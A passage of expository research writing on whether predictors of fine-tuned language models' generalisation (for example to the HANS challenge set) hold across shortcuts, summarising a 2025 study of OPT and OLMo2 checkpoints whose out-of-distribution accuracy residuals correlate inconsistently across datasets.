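Researchers could develop the predictor on 60 of the released runs, fix every threshold, and test it on the other 40. With only 40 test runs, an observed correlation of 0.65 would have a wide 95% interval, from about 0.42 to 0.80. They would then need to test the predictor on runs from other training recipes and other pretrained checkpoints, such as the 25 MultiBERTs. A separate intervention on the attention heads would show whether the sign helps produce the behavior.

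The hardest requirement for a predictor is a test on a second shortcut. Like the weight-space clusters, a predictor is most useful where no challenge set exists, so one developed on lexical overlap should also help predict accuracy on, for example, the numerical stress test.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, give reason to doubt that it would. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2, two families of generative models, on 128 inference examples at a time, with three runs per setting. During training they tracked accuracy on the familiar dataset and on seven others, including HANS. For each unfamiliar dataset *d*, they estimated the accuracy $f^d$ expected from the familiar score at checkpoint *t*, and kept the difference:

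$$e_t^{d}=s_t^{d}-f^{d}\!\left(s_t^{\text{familiar}}\right)$$

They then correlated these differences between datasets. If a model were learning one generally better way of doing inference, the correlations should be positive. Some pairs of datasets were positively correlated in one model but negatively correlated in another, and neither larger models nor a different training set produced a consistent pattern.

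These correlations compare checkpoints rather than finished runs with different seeds, and the models were trained on only 128 examples, far fewer than usual. The study also has one result that resembles BERT's. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 96.1 ± 0.1% on SNLI and 58.8 ± 5.6% on HANS, a much wider spread.
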